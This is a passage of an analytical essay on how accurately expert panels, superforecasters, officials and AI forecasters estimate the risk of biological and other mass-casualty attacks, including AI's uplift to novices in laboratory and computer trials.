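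Ignatius didn't publish any data. People usually cite an unpublished 2015 paper by Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, and his colleagues as the source, but Ignatius can't have relied on it. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, point out that fewer than a fifth of the paper's questions had closed when his column came out. They suggest that he may have seen the previous year's scores, but they don't know.

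### What Goldstein and colleagues compared

The paper covers 139 questions that both the Good Judgment Project's forecasters and the analysts in their market answered between August 2013 and May 2014. The market's average Brier score was 0.23. The project's best method scored 0.15, which is 34.7% lower when calculated from the unrounded scores.

The Brier score squares each error, so a 35% lower score means the probabilities themselves improved by less than 35%. If every error shrinks in the same proportion, the probabilities are about a fifth closer to the truth. A forecaster who had given 60% to events that then happened would instead give them 68%. That is still a useful improvement, especially for an agency that makes thousands of forecasts.

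The winning method took recent forecasts from a selection of volunteers and gave more weight to those with good track records, relevant expertise and favourable psychological test results. It then moved the weighted average closer to 0% or 100%. The volunteers included ordinary forecasters as well as superforecasters, so the 34.7% doesn't measure how superforecasters compare with analysts. A 2017 article by the project's own researchers wrongly credited superforecasters with the result.

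Goldstein and colleagues also chose this method after seeing how about twenty methods scored. Choosing a winner this way usually makes it look better than it is, but probably not by much here, since they report that several other methods scored within 2% of it.

*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), by the research consultancy Arb, reports two less famous results from the paper. The first is that the Good Judgment Project also ran a prediction market, which did about as well as the analysts' market. Institute for Progress' *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), by the two people who run Arb, puts the like-for-like difference at 10% in the outsiders' favour, which was not statistically significant. The second is that a plain average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market. So outsiders from much the same pool could do a third better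 than the analysts, about as well, or worse, depending on the method used to combine their forecasts.

Tetlock's own account fits this. In a quotation collected in AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, he says superforecasters beat the classified market by 25 or 30%, and the project's own public market by about the same margin. If so, the two markets must have been about equally accurate.

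### Were the terms equal?

Arb thinks the weighting and extremizing explain part of the 34.7% difference, since polls that combine forecasts cleverly tend to beat small markets. Secrecy makes a market more likely to be small because only people with clearances can trade. When few people trade, the price may hardly move after important news.

But markets don't always do worse than polls. In the tournament's fourth year, the superforecasters had a market of their own, and Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler report that its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the winning poll method. They say that no direct comparison of a superforecaster market with the analysts' market exists, and that this result is the closest the available data come to one. The indirect comparison uses data from two different years, and it compares the top 2% of the tournament's forecasters with all the analysts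 in the other market. Nobody has published a comparison with the top 2% of the analysts.

The two groups also had different incentives. One commenter on Arb's review says the volunteers received $150 in gift cards for a year's work, while the analysts played for points. Another, who co-wrote a paper on forecasting for the intelligence agencies, notes that some analysts may have treated the market as a break from their real jobs. Analysts could also choose which questions to answer, so an expert on the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the rouble.

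The scoring rule may also have helped the volunteers slightly. It averaged each question's daily scores, which gives the early days more weight when a question closes early because the event has happened. People in the polls could gain by raising their probabilities slightly on such questions. Traders in the two markets earned points under a different rule that didn't give them this incentive.

Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) list four ways to improve forecasts of geopolitical events: better forecasters, psychological interventions such as training, better algorithms, and finer response scales. An intelligence agency could adopt all four and still have its classified information.

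The rough tie between the two markets is therefore weak evidence that classified information doesn't improve forecasts. It might have improved the analysts' forecasts by a fifth, for example, while the volunteers' extra effort improved theirs by the same amount. The 139 questions may also be too few to detect a modest difference in either direction. To isolate the value of classified information, someone would have to give the same people the same questions with and without it.

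### Before and after reading a secret report

Stastny and Lehner came close to doing this, but they were testing whether the analysts' market was more accurate than the agencies' written reports. They took 99 forecasts from 41 reports, each the agreed view of analysts from several agencies, and posted them as questions on the market. Because the reports used phrases such as "moderate confidence", five experienced analysts read them and judged what probability each forecast implied.

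The market was more accurate than the reports. Its probabilities were on average 30 percentage points away from what happened, compared with 42 for the reports. The market had more recent news, because each question was asked at least 13 days after the matching report, and sometimes more than seven months after. But its lead was smallest where the delay was longest, and it still led when readers adjusted the reports' forecasts for current events.

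Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, doubted that the readers had measured the reports at all. Each reader gave a personal forecast first and then interpreted the report, so their own views could easily have coloured the interpretation. Readers who forecast badly themselves also produced bad scores for the reports. He reanalysed the data using Brier scores:

| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
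| Analysts' market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecast, before the report | 0.194 |
| Report, as the readers interpreted it | 0.252 |
| Report, adjusted for current events | 0.238 |
| Readers' own forecast, after the report | 0.150 |

Five people working alone had matched a market with hundreds of regular traders, which makes it hard to credit the market's success to the wisdom of crowds. Mandel adds that the comparison was unfair to the analysts who wrote the reports. They usually couldn't choose their topics or deadlines, got little feedback on their accuracy, and had to answer to their superiors for what they wrote.

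His objection about the readers is reasonable, but the correlation he relies on doesn't show how large the problem was. Two forecasts of the same events should be correlated even if neither influences the other. Policymakers also have to interpret phrases like "moderate confidence". In more than a quarter of the questions with several readers, the readers' interpretations differed by at least 50 percentage points.

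The second and last rows of the table matter most for a misuse panel. The readers' average score improved by about 23% after they read a restricted report, but their forecasts got better 113 times and worse 91 times, a difference that could be due to chance. These readers already had clearances, so this comparison doesn't show how much their access helped overall.

In 37 cases, readers moved their own forecast away from the one they thought the report implied, and 32 of those moves were improvements. Stastny and Lehner conclude that the reports' analysis was useful even when their forecasts weren't. The number of cases is small, but the finding suggests that a former official's probability may not be enough without the analysis behind it, which the official can't share.

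### How well do officials judge probabilities?

The best evidence in the officials' favour comes from Canada. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that a government intelligence unit made between 2005 and 2011. Unusually, its analysts gave numerical probabilities. They were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their average Brier score was 0.074, where lower is better. Forecasting the events' overall frequency every time would have scored 0.240.

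Where the analysts erred, they were mostly too cautious. This was more pronounced on difficult questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers.

The study left out forecasts with unclear outcomes or without numbers, but counting them as uncertain still gives scores below 0.1. A more serious limitation is that no outsiders answered the same questions. Some of the questions may have been easy for anyone who followed the region, and Brier scores from different sets of questions aren't comparable.

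Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, found much poorer accuracy. He surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty countries, at four institutions that train people for senior posts. They gave probabilities for statements such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they called 90% likely were true only 57% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50% to everything.

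They had some knowledge, since the statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. A group recruited online took the same survey as one of the classes and was about as overconfident.

Friedman's officials answered 30 to 40 questions quickly, without files or colleagues, while the Canadian forecasts came from finished intelligence reports. Most of Friedman's officials were also not analysts, unlike the Canadians. A former official on a misuse panel falls somewhere in between. He or she knows the subject well and has several hours to think, but has no files and nobody to review the answer.

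The two studies also support opposite corrections to the same forecast. Mandel and Barnes found that making the Canadian forecasts more extreme could improve them, which on the unit's scale meant turning 10% into 0%. Friedman advises officials who think something unlikely to treat its probability as closer to 40% than 10%. Neither correction makes sense for an epidemic, because the first would reduce the estimated risk to zero and the second would raise a 0.3% estimate above 25%. Each correction suits the questions in its own study, where a large share of the events happened or the statements were true.

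Another of Friedman's findings may carry over better. He asked some officials for the chance that a statement was true and others for the chance that its opposite was. The two averages should have added up to 100%, but they typically came to 110%. People seem to find it easier to imagine why a claim might be true than why it might be false. An official asked for the probability that terrorists are working on a virus may therefore give too high a number, whatever the files contained. Officials can probably reduce both this bias and their overconfidence. Those who spent about two minutes reading about their predecessors' mistakes improved their average score from 0.291 to 0.274 (lower is better).

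### The secret label

People also tend to overrate information because it is secret. In experiments, Travers, Van Boven and Judd found that people gave information more weight and thought it was of higher quality when they were told it was secret, which they called the secrecy heuristic. A commenter on Arb's review suggests that this bias may have hurt the analysts in the tournament, who could have trusted a weak intercept over a good newspaper report.

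On a misuse panel, the label "classified" could distort estimates twice. A former official may have given a report too much weight because it was classified, and the other members may then give the official's view too much weight for the same reason. A biologist on the panel might raise an estimate fivefold when the evidence justified an increase of only 50%, and would have no way to check.

The secrecy heuristic doesn't mean that secrets are usually worthless, though. Agencies classify some information precisely because it is accurate and hard to get.

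### From tournament questions to hidden plots

Tournament organisers need questions they can score, and they can't easily score a question about an event that never becomes public. The analysts' market normally settled its questions from BBC, Reuters or Economist reporting, and most of those in Stastny and Lehner's study were open for between several months and a year. The tournaments therefore left out most of the questions where classified access would help most, such as how many people tried to make a biological weapon last year.

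Superforecasters' habit of starting from past frequencies also works less well on those questions. The public record is nearly complete for wars, elections and oil prices, but it may not be for plots. If the specialists Righetti spoke to are right about ricin, a forecaster who carefully counted the public cases would start with an estimate more than thirty times too low.

Percentage leads in Brier scores are also a poor guide to skill at forecasting rare events. After a single year without an epidemic, a forecast of 0.3% would have a Brier score 96% better than a forecast of 1.5%, even though one such year is almost no evidence of which forecast was more accurate.

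Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine was more like a hidden plot than most tournament questions are, because a few people controlled the decision and were concealing it. The Institute for Progress recounts that US intelligence was describing the risk as notable by early December 2021 and later as very high. Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, didn't put the probability above 50% until mid-February, days before the invasion. In this case, the insiders seem to have had better information and to have used it well.

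Iraq is the obvious counterexample. In 2002, American analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, but the tubes were for conventional rockets. Friedman thinks the analysts may have been more likely to make this mistake because they started by asking whether Iraq was building nuclear weapons. Both cases are famous because of how they turned out, so they are a poor guide to how often secret evidence helps. But they show that it can greatly help or greatly mislead analysts on the kind of question a misuse panel would ask.

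In Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’*, Good Judgment's Warren Hatch concedes that its forecasts add little when there isn't much public information, such as on political decisions based on classified data. He has also argued for combining superforecasters with experts. A project on infectious diseases offers some support for this. Experienced forecasters did 3% better than the average expert across 217 problems, but experts with forecasting experience did best.

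Some parts of a misuse estimate resemble tournament questions, such as when an AI system will pass a certain test or how many novices will finish a laboratory task. The answers soon become public, and superforecasters predicted the novice results better than experts did. Outsiders with a good record deserve a lot of weight on these questions. But a superforecaster's record on oil prices gives little reason to prefer their estimate of how often people attempt misuse over one from someone who has read the case files.

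### AI forecasters

The skill that made superforecasters valuable is becoming more widely available. AI systems took the top two places in the September 2026 Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). No AI had won the contest before.

Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports a separate comparison on questions from May to August. A team of ten professional forecasters finished 0.26 points per question ahead of a team of the ten best bots, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026 but had been 20 points a year before that.

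An organiser could now have bots estimate every parameter in Righetti's model each week, for much less than the $400 he paid each superforecaster. The bots could also follow new research and flag contradictory answers. But these contests, like IARPA's, use questions whose answers become public, so the results don't show that bots can estimate how many plots stayed hidden. Several bots may also rely on the same articles, in which case their agreement would add little evidence.

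Governments can combine open forecasts with secret information by giving the forecasts to their intelligence analysts. A 2026 opinion piece in Jewish World Review describes a poll run by Sweden's defence research agency that sends the forecasts of 20,000 volunteers to Ukrainian intelligence. Analysts there can compare the forecasts with their own sources. An agency could do the same with bots' forecasts, or run the bots on its classified files, which might increase its advantage in accuracy over the public. An outside panel using the same bots would still have to start from the eight public ricin incidents that Righetti found.

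## How accurate have such panels been on weapons and biology?

Forecasting tournaments mostly leave out attacks that kill large numbers of people, because such attacks are too rare for forecasts about them to be scored. The record on weapons and biology therefore comes from a handful of one-off exercises. The panel for one of the earliest, in 2005, included former heads of the CIA and the Defense Department.

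### Senator Lugar's survey

Richard Lugar, then chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, wanted to draw attention to the spread of dangerous weapons. In late 2004 and early 2005, his office sent questions to 132 security experts he and his staff had picked. Eighty-five answered, some after a call from Lugar himself. Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024) reviewed the results for the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*.

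Few other published panels of former officials have given explicit probabilities. The review's appendix, by Baxter, Booker and Scouras (2024), reproduces a magazine notice that names some of the respondents. They include the former CIA director James Woolsey, the former defense secretary William Cohen, and David Kay, who had led the Iraq Survey Group. Officials then serving in the Bush administration did not take part.

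The nuclear question covered attacks by anyone, including governments, while the other three were about terrorists. "Radiological" meant a dirty bomb that affects a major part of a city.

| Kind of attack | Median, within 5 years | Median, within 10 years | Average, within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 10% | 20% | 29.2% |
| Biological | 10% | 20% | 32.6% |
| Chemical | 15% | 15% | 30.5% |
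| Radiological | 25% | 40% | 39.8% |

None of these attacks had happened when Booker and colleagues wrote, almost twenty years later. It is tempting to conclude that the experts were far too worried. But a forecast of 20% allows for a quiet decade four times out of five. If the four ten-year medians were right and the risks were independent, the chance of no attack of any kind was

0.80 × 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.60 ≈ 0.33

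or about one in three. Someone who had put all four risks near zero would have been almost certain of a quiet decade, so the outcome favours that person over the panel by about three to one. That is weak evidence. It becomes weaker still if the risks rise and fall together, as they would if they all depended on the strength of the same terrorist groups. In the extreme case, the chance of a quiet decade would be 60%, which is the chance of no dirty bomb.

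The averages look worse than the medians, since they give the same decade without an attack only a 20% chance. If the risks implied by the medians had continued for a second decade, the chance of no attack in twenty years would be about 11%, but nobody asked the panel about a second decade.

Booker and colleagues call the experts' predictive ability poor, partly because the average five-year answers imply roughly a 50% chance of no attack of each kind over fifteen years, which they compare to flipping a coin. This is a weak argument, because an outcome that had a 50% chance shouldn't surprise anyone. The four kinds taken together are stronger evidence against the experts, because the same averages imply about an 8% chance of fifteen years without any attack.

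Another of their calculations shows how little a few years without an attack should change a forecast. They used Bayes' rule to update the experts' answers for the absence of attacks, which lowered the average five-year nuclear risk from 16.4% to 12.8% and the ten-year risk from 29.2% to 23.2%. They offer this only as an illustration, because they don't trust the survey enough to base estimates on it.

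Lugar's report also put the combined risk of an attack as high as 50% over five years and 70% over ten. Booker and colleagues write that no combination of the medians or averages produces those figures. But combining the medians as if the risks were independent gives 48% and 67%, and Lugar's staff may have rounded these up.

### What the answers were made of

About 12% of the answers to the probability questions lay between 50% and 59%. Only about 4% lay between 40% and 49%, and another 4% between 60% and 69%. Lugar's charts don't show how many answers were exactly 50%, but Booker and colleagues think many experts chose that number. People often say "fifty-fifty" to mean they have no idea. An organiser who takes the answer literally will record an alarming forecast, and enough of these answers will raise the average.

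Booker and colleagues also reconstructed 651 individual answers from the charts. The type of weapon and the time span together explained only 8% of the variation, so you could not predict much about an expert's number from knowing whether the question was about a nuclear explosion within five years or a dirty bomb within ten. Much of the remaining variation presumably came from differences between the experts, whose answers to several questions ranged from 0% to 100%. The median estimate for chemical weapons was 15% over both five and ten years, which taken literally means there is no risk in the second five years.

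Almost everyone answered almost every question, although no one could have been an expert on all of them. Booker and colleagues conclude that many answers were not expert views, and they partly blame experts who should have declined to answer. Asking a virologist about the attempt rate in an AI misuse survey creates the same problem.

Lugar's report lists the respondents' names but doesn't link them to their answers. According to Baxter and colleagues, researchers working on a cost-benefit study of nuclear terrorism asked Lugar's office for the raw, anonymous responses, but the office declined because of privacy concerns. So nobody outside the office can check whether Woolsey and the other former officials gave higher or lower estimates than the academics.

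Carl Bialik of the Wall Street Journal suggested in 2005 that arms experts naturally overstate risk, because greater risk makes their expertise more valuable. The quiet decade is consistent with his suggestion, but also with good judgment and ordinary luck.

Lugar had warned that his survey was not a scientific poll. Booker and colleagues found 119 later documents that cited it, and only 14 openly criticised its methods or results. Many quoted the median or average, but few mentioned how widely the experts disagreed. The same could easily happen to the 0.3% and 1.5% from the 2025 study of AI and biology.

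### A warning about 2013

In December 2008, a commission created by Congress and led by former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent published *World at Risk*. Its members had received government briefings, which gave them more access to current secret information than most of Lugar's panel had. The commission warned that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013 unless the world acted decisively and urgently.

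No mass-casualty attack of that kind followed, though a defender could stretch the forecast to include the ricin letters of 2013. The "unless" makes the warning hard to score, because anyone can credit the lack of an attack to decisive action. But the commission doesn't seem to have thought that its condition had been met. In January 2010, it gave the US government a failing grade for its preparations to respond quickly to a biological attack.

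If "more likely than not" meant just over 50%, five years without an attack were about twice as likely under a near-zero estimate of the risk as under that forecast. This is even weaker evidence than Lugar's decade without one.

The commission's figure is also close to the 48% that Lugar's five-year medians imply. The briefings may have contained nothing that would have changed the earlier panel's estimates, or both groups may have shared the widespread fears that followed the attacks of September 2001. The commissioners may also have known about the survey. Without a probability from before the briefings, there is no way to tell how classified access changed their estimate.

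### The virology test

Forecasts about AI can be checked sooner. In the survey by Williams and colleagues, most participants expected AI to match the top team on the Virology Capabilities Test only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had matched that team by April 2025, about two months after the survey closed. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, most experts expected the capabilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040. The institute thinks AI can probably already do another of the things the survey asked about, which is to give strong answers to long questions about biological threats.

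The participants lacked unclassified information about how well models already performed on the test. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped create the test, reports the scores in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their own specialities, while o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. The first model to beat the median virologist was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, ten months before the survey began, though this is a lower bar than matching the best team. The results were not published until 2025. Current scores would probably have helped the panel more than access to classified information.

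Models have improved since. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0%. It outperformed every human expert who had taken the test, as only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done before. (The experts often answer only some of the questions.)

Developers also publish their judgments in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treats the model as having "CB-1" capabilities, which concern known chemical and biological weapons, but not "CB-2" capabilities, which concern new ones. The company says this judgment is much less clear than it was for earlier models. It also thinks that without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

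Anthropic came to the same conclusion for the later Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". It says a CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, while a CB-2 model could stand in for rare experts. MCNAIR's outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, notes that the judgment depends heavily on labour-intensive tests.

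These labels describe what a model could help someone do, so they don't give the probability of an attack. But they make it hard to defend a panel's estimate that assumes such help is still five years away.

### Novices in a laboratory

A model can answer written questions about laboratory work well and still be of little use to a beginner at the bench. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Most of the team worked at Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, and Righetti was one of the senior authors.

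Researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. One group could use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with their safety filters off, while the other could use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked by themselves on five harmless tasks that together resembled the work of making a virus. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks.

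Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. Because there were only nine successes in total, the results are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI raising it 2.6-fold.

The AI group tended to do better on other measures. On the core task that most people managed, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

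Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and those with AI found it less helpful at the end than in the second week. Two in five never showed the models a picture of their work. More skilful users might have got more help from the models.

The trial also made some things easier than they would be for an attacker. Participants received a working laboratory and materials, and did the tasks separately rather than as one project. The models are now more than a year old, and several generations have replaced them. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate of what the best AI can do.

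### Who predicted the trial best?

Before the results were in, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of each group would complete the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had also assumed success rates when deciding how many people to recruit.

| | Without AI | With AI | Implied effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% | 2.0 times |
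| Median virologist | 30% | 40% | 1.3 times |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 times |
| Assumption used to plan the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 times |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 times |

The median biosecurity expert fell between the superforecasters and the virologists. The trial's designers overestimated both success rates by more than the median forecaster did, even though they had run pilot tests and consulted experts.

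Bad luck could explain why the overall forecast for the group without AI was too high, since a true success rate of 12% would produce five or fewer successes about one time in eleven. It can't explain why the forecasts for the group with AI were too high, because even if the superforecasters' 16% had been the true rate, four or fewer successes would happen less than once in 200 trials.

The ranking of the three groups is less certain. None of the differences that Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant. When they repeatedly resampled the forecasters, the order stayed the same in more than three-quarters of the samples, which is suggestive, but the order could easily be due to chance. All 77 people were also predicting the same trial, so an unusual result would have made the same forecasters look good on every question about it.

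The virologists look better in the last column. They greatly overestimated how well beginners would do in a laboratory, perhaps because the work has become routine for them. But they expected the smallest proportional benefit from AI, and their factor of 1.3 is close to the 1.4 that Hong and colleagues later estimated for a typical task. An organiser who dropped the virologists for misjudging success rates might lose the group with the best sense of how much AI helps. The comparison is rough, because the 1.3 is one median divided by another and the 1.4 refers to single tasks.

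Forecasters expected too little from AI on a written test and too much from it in the laboratory, so the two AI results show no consistent bias towards alarm or complacency. The first mistake would make misuse risk look too distant and the second would make it look too large, so a panel could make both and still arrive at a reasonable estimate.

### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger benefit when novices worked entirely on computers. The researchers, mainly from Scale AI and SecureBio, gave 57 people difficult biology problems from eight sets of questions and tasks. Some participants had up to 13 hours for a problem. As in the laboratory trial, the models dated from mid-2025.

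Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to more than 17% with AI, or about three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues' figure of 4.16 times is a ratio of odds. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI averaged 27.7%, while experts without it scored 22.2%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison.

AI working alone usually did better than novices using it, so the novices weren't getting the best results the models could give. Nine in ten novices showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. On one long virology problem, novices with AI did no better than those without it, possibly because the organisers had given both groups the key scientific paper. If so, some of AI's advantage on other problems came from finding the right information.

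The study has weaknesses. The ten people who answered most of the written questions alternated between working with and without AI, and always knew which condition they were in. Some participants had experience testing language models, which most would-be attackers presumably lack. Still, the difference between the two studies is too large to dismiss. Models released at about the same time helped beginners a great deal with questions about biology but, at most, modestly with the practical work.

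### Did the panels contradict each other?

In early 2025, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team of virologists. AI then reached that level, but when Parry and colleagues surveyed their 77 forecasters later that year, the median risk for 2028 was still 0.3%. It fell to 0.2% after the forecasters saw the trial results. The increase the first panel predicted seems not to have appeared in the later estimates.

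The surveys' different definitions of the event don't explain this. The first survey counted outbreaks with more than 100,000 deaths, while the second also counted any that caused $1 trillion in damage. The broader definition should have made the second estimate higher.

The panels contained different people. The middle half of the second panel's estimates spanned a factor of 200, so a slightly different group could have produced a noticeably different median. Superforecasters also made up a larger share of the second panel, although the Forecasting Research Institute says superforecasters and experts gave similar answers in the first survey.

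Some members of the second panel may not have known that AI had matched the virologists, and those who didn't would have had no reason to raise their estimates. The biosecurity experts probably knew, since it was prominent news in their field, but a generalist could easily have missed it. Parry and colleagues' summary doesn't report whether anyone asked the panel.

Those who did know had also learned of other developments, including stronger safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic had turned on for some models. The first panel had expected such safeguards, together with DNA screening, to remove most of the added risk.

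The panels look more consistent when the question is about practical success. The first panel's median estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and the second panel's was 1.3% if half of the novices in a repeat of the trial completed the core tasks. These conditions differ, but most of the second panel thought that success in the trial would go along with the ability to make influenza virus. The first panel may have assumed that a model able to pass the virology test would soon bring such practical success. If so, the second panel could accept the same link between laboratory skill and risk and still reasonably refuse to raise its estimates in response to a written test.

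Forecasters would contradict themselves only if they gave 1.5% assuming the condition was met, then learned that it had been met and nothing else important, and went back to 0.3%. The Forecasting Research Institute could look for such people by questioning its original 68 participants again. Parry and colleagues got 65 of their 77 forecasters to answer a second time.

### Can anyone validate these forecasts?

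Some critics think the whole exercise is mistaken. In a 2009 report on rare events, written with terrorism and weapons of mass destruction in mind, JASON argued that nobody can validate a model that predicts something that has never happened, and that governments shouldn't rely on unvalidated models. Booker and colleagues quote critics of Lugar's survey, including Raymond Juzaitis, then at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, who told Congress that there were "too many human factors involved" for such calculations.

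Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make a similar argument about human extinction in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They say these forecasts rest on neither comparable past cases nor a tested theory, so the numbers make personal guesses look more precise than they are. A good record on ordinary questions doesn't reassure them, because a forecaster can greatly exaggerate very small risks with little effect on their accuracy score.

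The critics are right that no company can wait to check the final number, since it would take nearly two centuries of years without an incident to show whether 0.3% or 1.5% was the better estimate. But a company still has to decide whether to use safeguards, even if nobody gives it a number. If it releases a model without them, it is acting as if the risk were small.

Forecasters can also reply that they can test many of the steps behind the final number. For example, Righetti's main AI scenario assumes ten extra successes per hundred science graduates in a three-month trial. The trial by Hong and colleagues was a shorter and easier version of that test, with mostly undergraduate participants. Its results are compatible with a gain of at most about six percentage points. So for the models of mid-2025, the trial doesn't support raising the estimate from Righetti's baseline of 0.15% to the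 1.05% in his AI scenario. A repeat with current models could give a different result.

Parry and colleagues have collected forecasts for repeats of the trial. The median forecaster expects 7% of novices with AI to succeed if it is repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the answers for 2026 lie between 6% and 7.5%, which is remarkably close agreement given that chance alone could easily move the result of a trial this size by three points in either direction. If 25% succeeded in a repeat, the forecasters would have been clearly wrong. They have already estimated the risk of a large outbreak given that result, and their median is 0.7%, assuming that only 5% of the group without AI succeeded.

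Success on these steps doesn't validate the rest of the estimate, because a forecaster can accurately predict what novices will do in a laboratory without knowing how many people want to cause an epidemic. The 15 people who best predicted the trial gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole panel. That difference is small given that individual answers vary by a factor of hundreds.

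The attempt rate is much harder to test. An organiser could ask how many people American prosecutors will charge next year with possessing a biological weapon, and score the answers afterwards. That would show who understands the public cases, but it would not test the claim specialists made to Righetti that ricin plots were far more common than the record suggests, because they were talking about cases that never become public.

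## How should disagreement within and between panels be read?

The 77 people who forecast the laboratory trial gave a median risk of 0.3% for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, but the middle half of their answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. As yearly rates, the ends of that range would mean one such outbreak about every 20,000 years or one every century. If an outbreak killed 100,000 people, the low estimate would imply 5 expected deaths a year and the high estimate 1,000.

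A company that sees only the median can't tell how far apart the panel's estimates are. It also needs to know why the members disagree. If a few of them know of foiled plots, the company should pay special attention to their estimates, but if half the panel misread the question, the organisers should ask it again.

### How far apart people are

Nuclear war is a useful comparison because the question is just as hard and there are more experts. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked for the probability that nuclear weapons will kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045.

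| Question | Group | Median | Middle half of answers | Top of that range divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak in 2028 | All 77 forecasters | 0.3% | 0.005–1% | 200 |
| Outbreak in 2028 | The 15 who best predicted the trial | 0.18% | 0.01–0.725% | 73 |
| Nuclear catastrophe by 2045 | 110 experts | 5% | 1–18.5% | 19 |
| Nuclear catastrophe by 2045 | 41 superforecasters | 1% | 0.15–2.3% | 15 |
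| Nuclear catastrophe by 2045 | 401 members of the public | 10% | 1–35% | 35 |

People who forecast the trial well still disagreed about the outbreak risk. Most of the disagreement was within the groups, not between experts and superforecasters. The two groups' median nuclear estimates differed by a factor of five, but even the middle half of estimates within each group spanned a factor of 15 or more. Similarly, some of the ranges given by Righetti's eleven reviewers didn't overlap at all, and the uncertainty within each group was much larger than the differences between the experts, the superforecasters and Righetti himself.

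### Evidence, comparisons and wording

Panelists can disagree because they have seen different evidence, such as a classified file, a company's private test results, or a published benchmark score that only some of them know about.

They can also start from different comparisons. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), teams had to decide what counts as a past use of biological weapons. Some forecasters wanted to count only confirmed, successful attacks. Others would have included suspected or attempted ones, or cases where someone might have used such a weapon if they could have got one. Most chose the strict count, which gave them a starting rate of zero for most of the questions, according to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

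Righetti's methods for estimating the attempt rate show how much this choice matters. The methods other than the survey used only public information, and their estimates ranged from 0.00002 to 0.1 attempts per million people a year, a factor of 5,000.

People who accept the same facts may still draw opposite conclusions. Four of Righetti's reviewers thought people with technical degrees were less likely to turn to mass violence, for reasons such as their better incomes, and two argued the reverse. In the nuclear survey, about half of the experts said an accidental nuclear explosion would make them think a catastrophe was more likely. Roughly 15% of participants would lower their estimate because they thought the shock might push governments to act.

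Unclear wording can also add to disagreement. In the survey of 68 people, answers about whether a known virus design could cause an epidemic fell into two clusters. Some people who answered above 95% pointed to viruses behind past pandemics, although those viruses wouldn't necessarily cause a new one today. Many also seemed unsure whether to allow for public-health measures. Righetti's interviews suggest experts really do disagree on the subject, so clearer wording might have narrowed the split without removing it.

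His own reviewers interpreted some questions differently even after reading a long explanation. In his second AI scenario, the AI also helps with finding dangerous viruses. One reviewer left their forecast unchanged because they thought a known virus already met that condition. Another distinguished little between the scenarios because the AI in the first one already sounded capable of the extra work. Anyone who saw only their numbers might have concluded that both thought virus discovery was unimportant.

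### Very small probabilities

Few people have practice telling a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 10,000, so Righetti gave his reviewers familiar figures for comparison. A randomly chosen person has about a 1 in 140 chance of being a millionaire, and a randomly chosen American has about a 1 in 15,000 chance of being a Harvard student. At least a quarter of the forecasters in the outbreak survey put the chance of a large outbreak in 2028 below 1 in 15,000. Some may have meant a probability that low, while others may have meant only "very unlikely".

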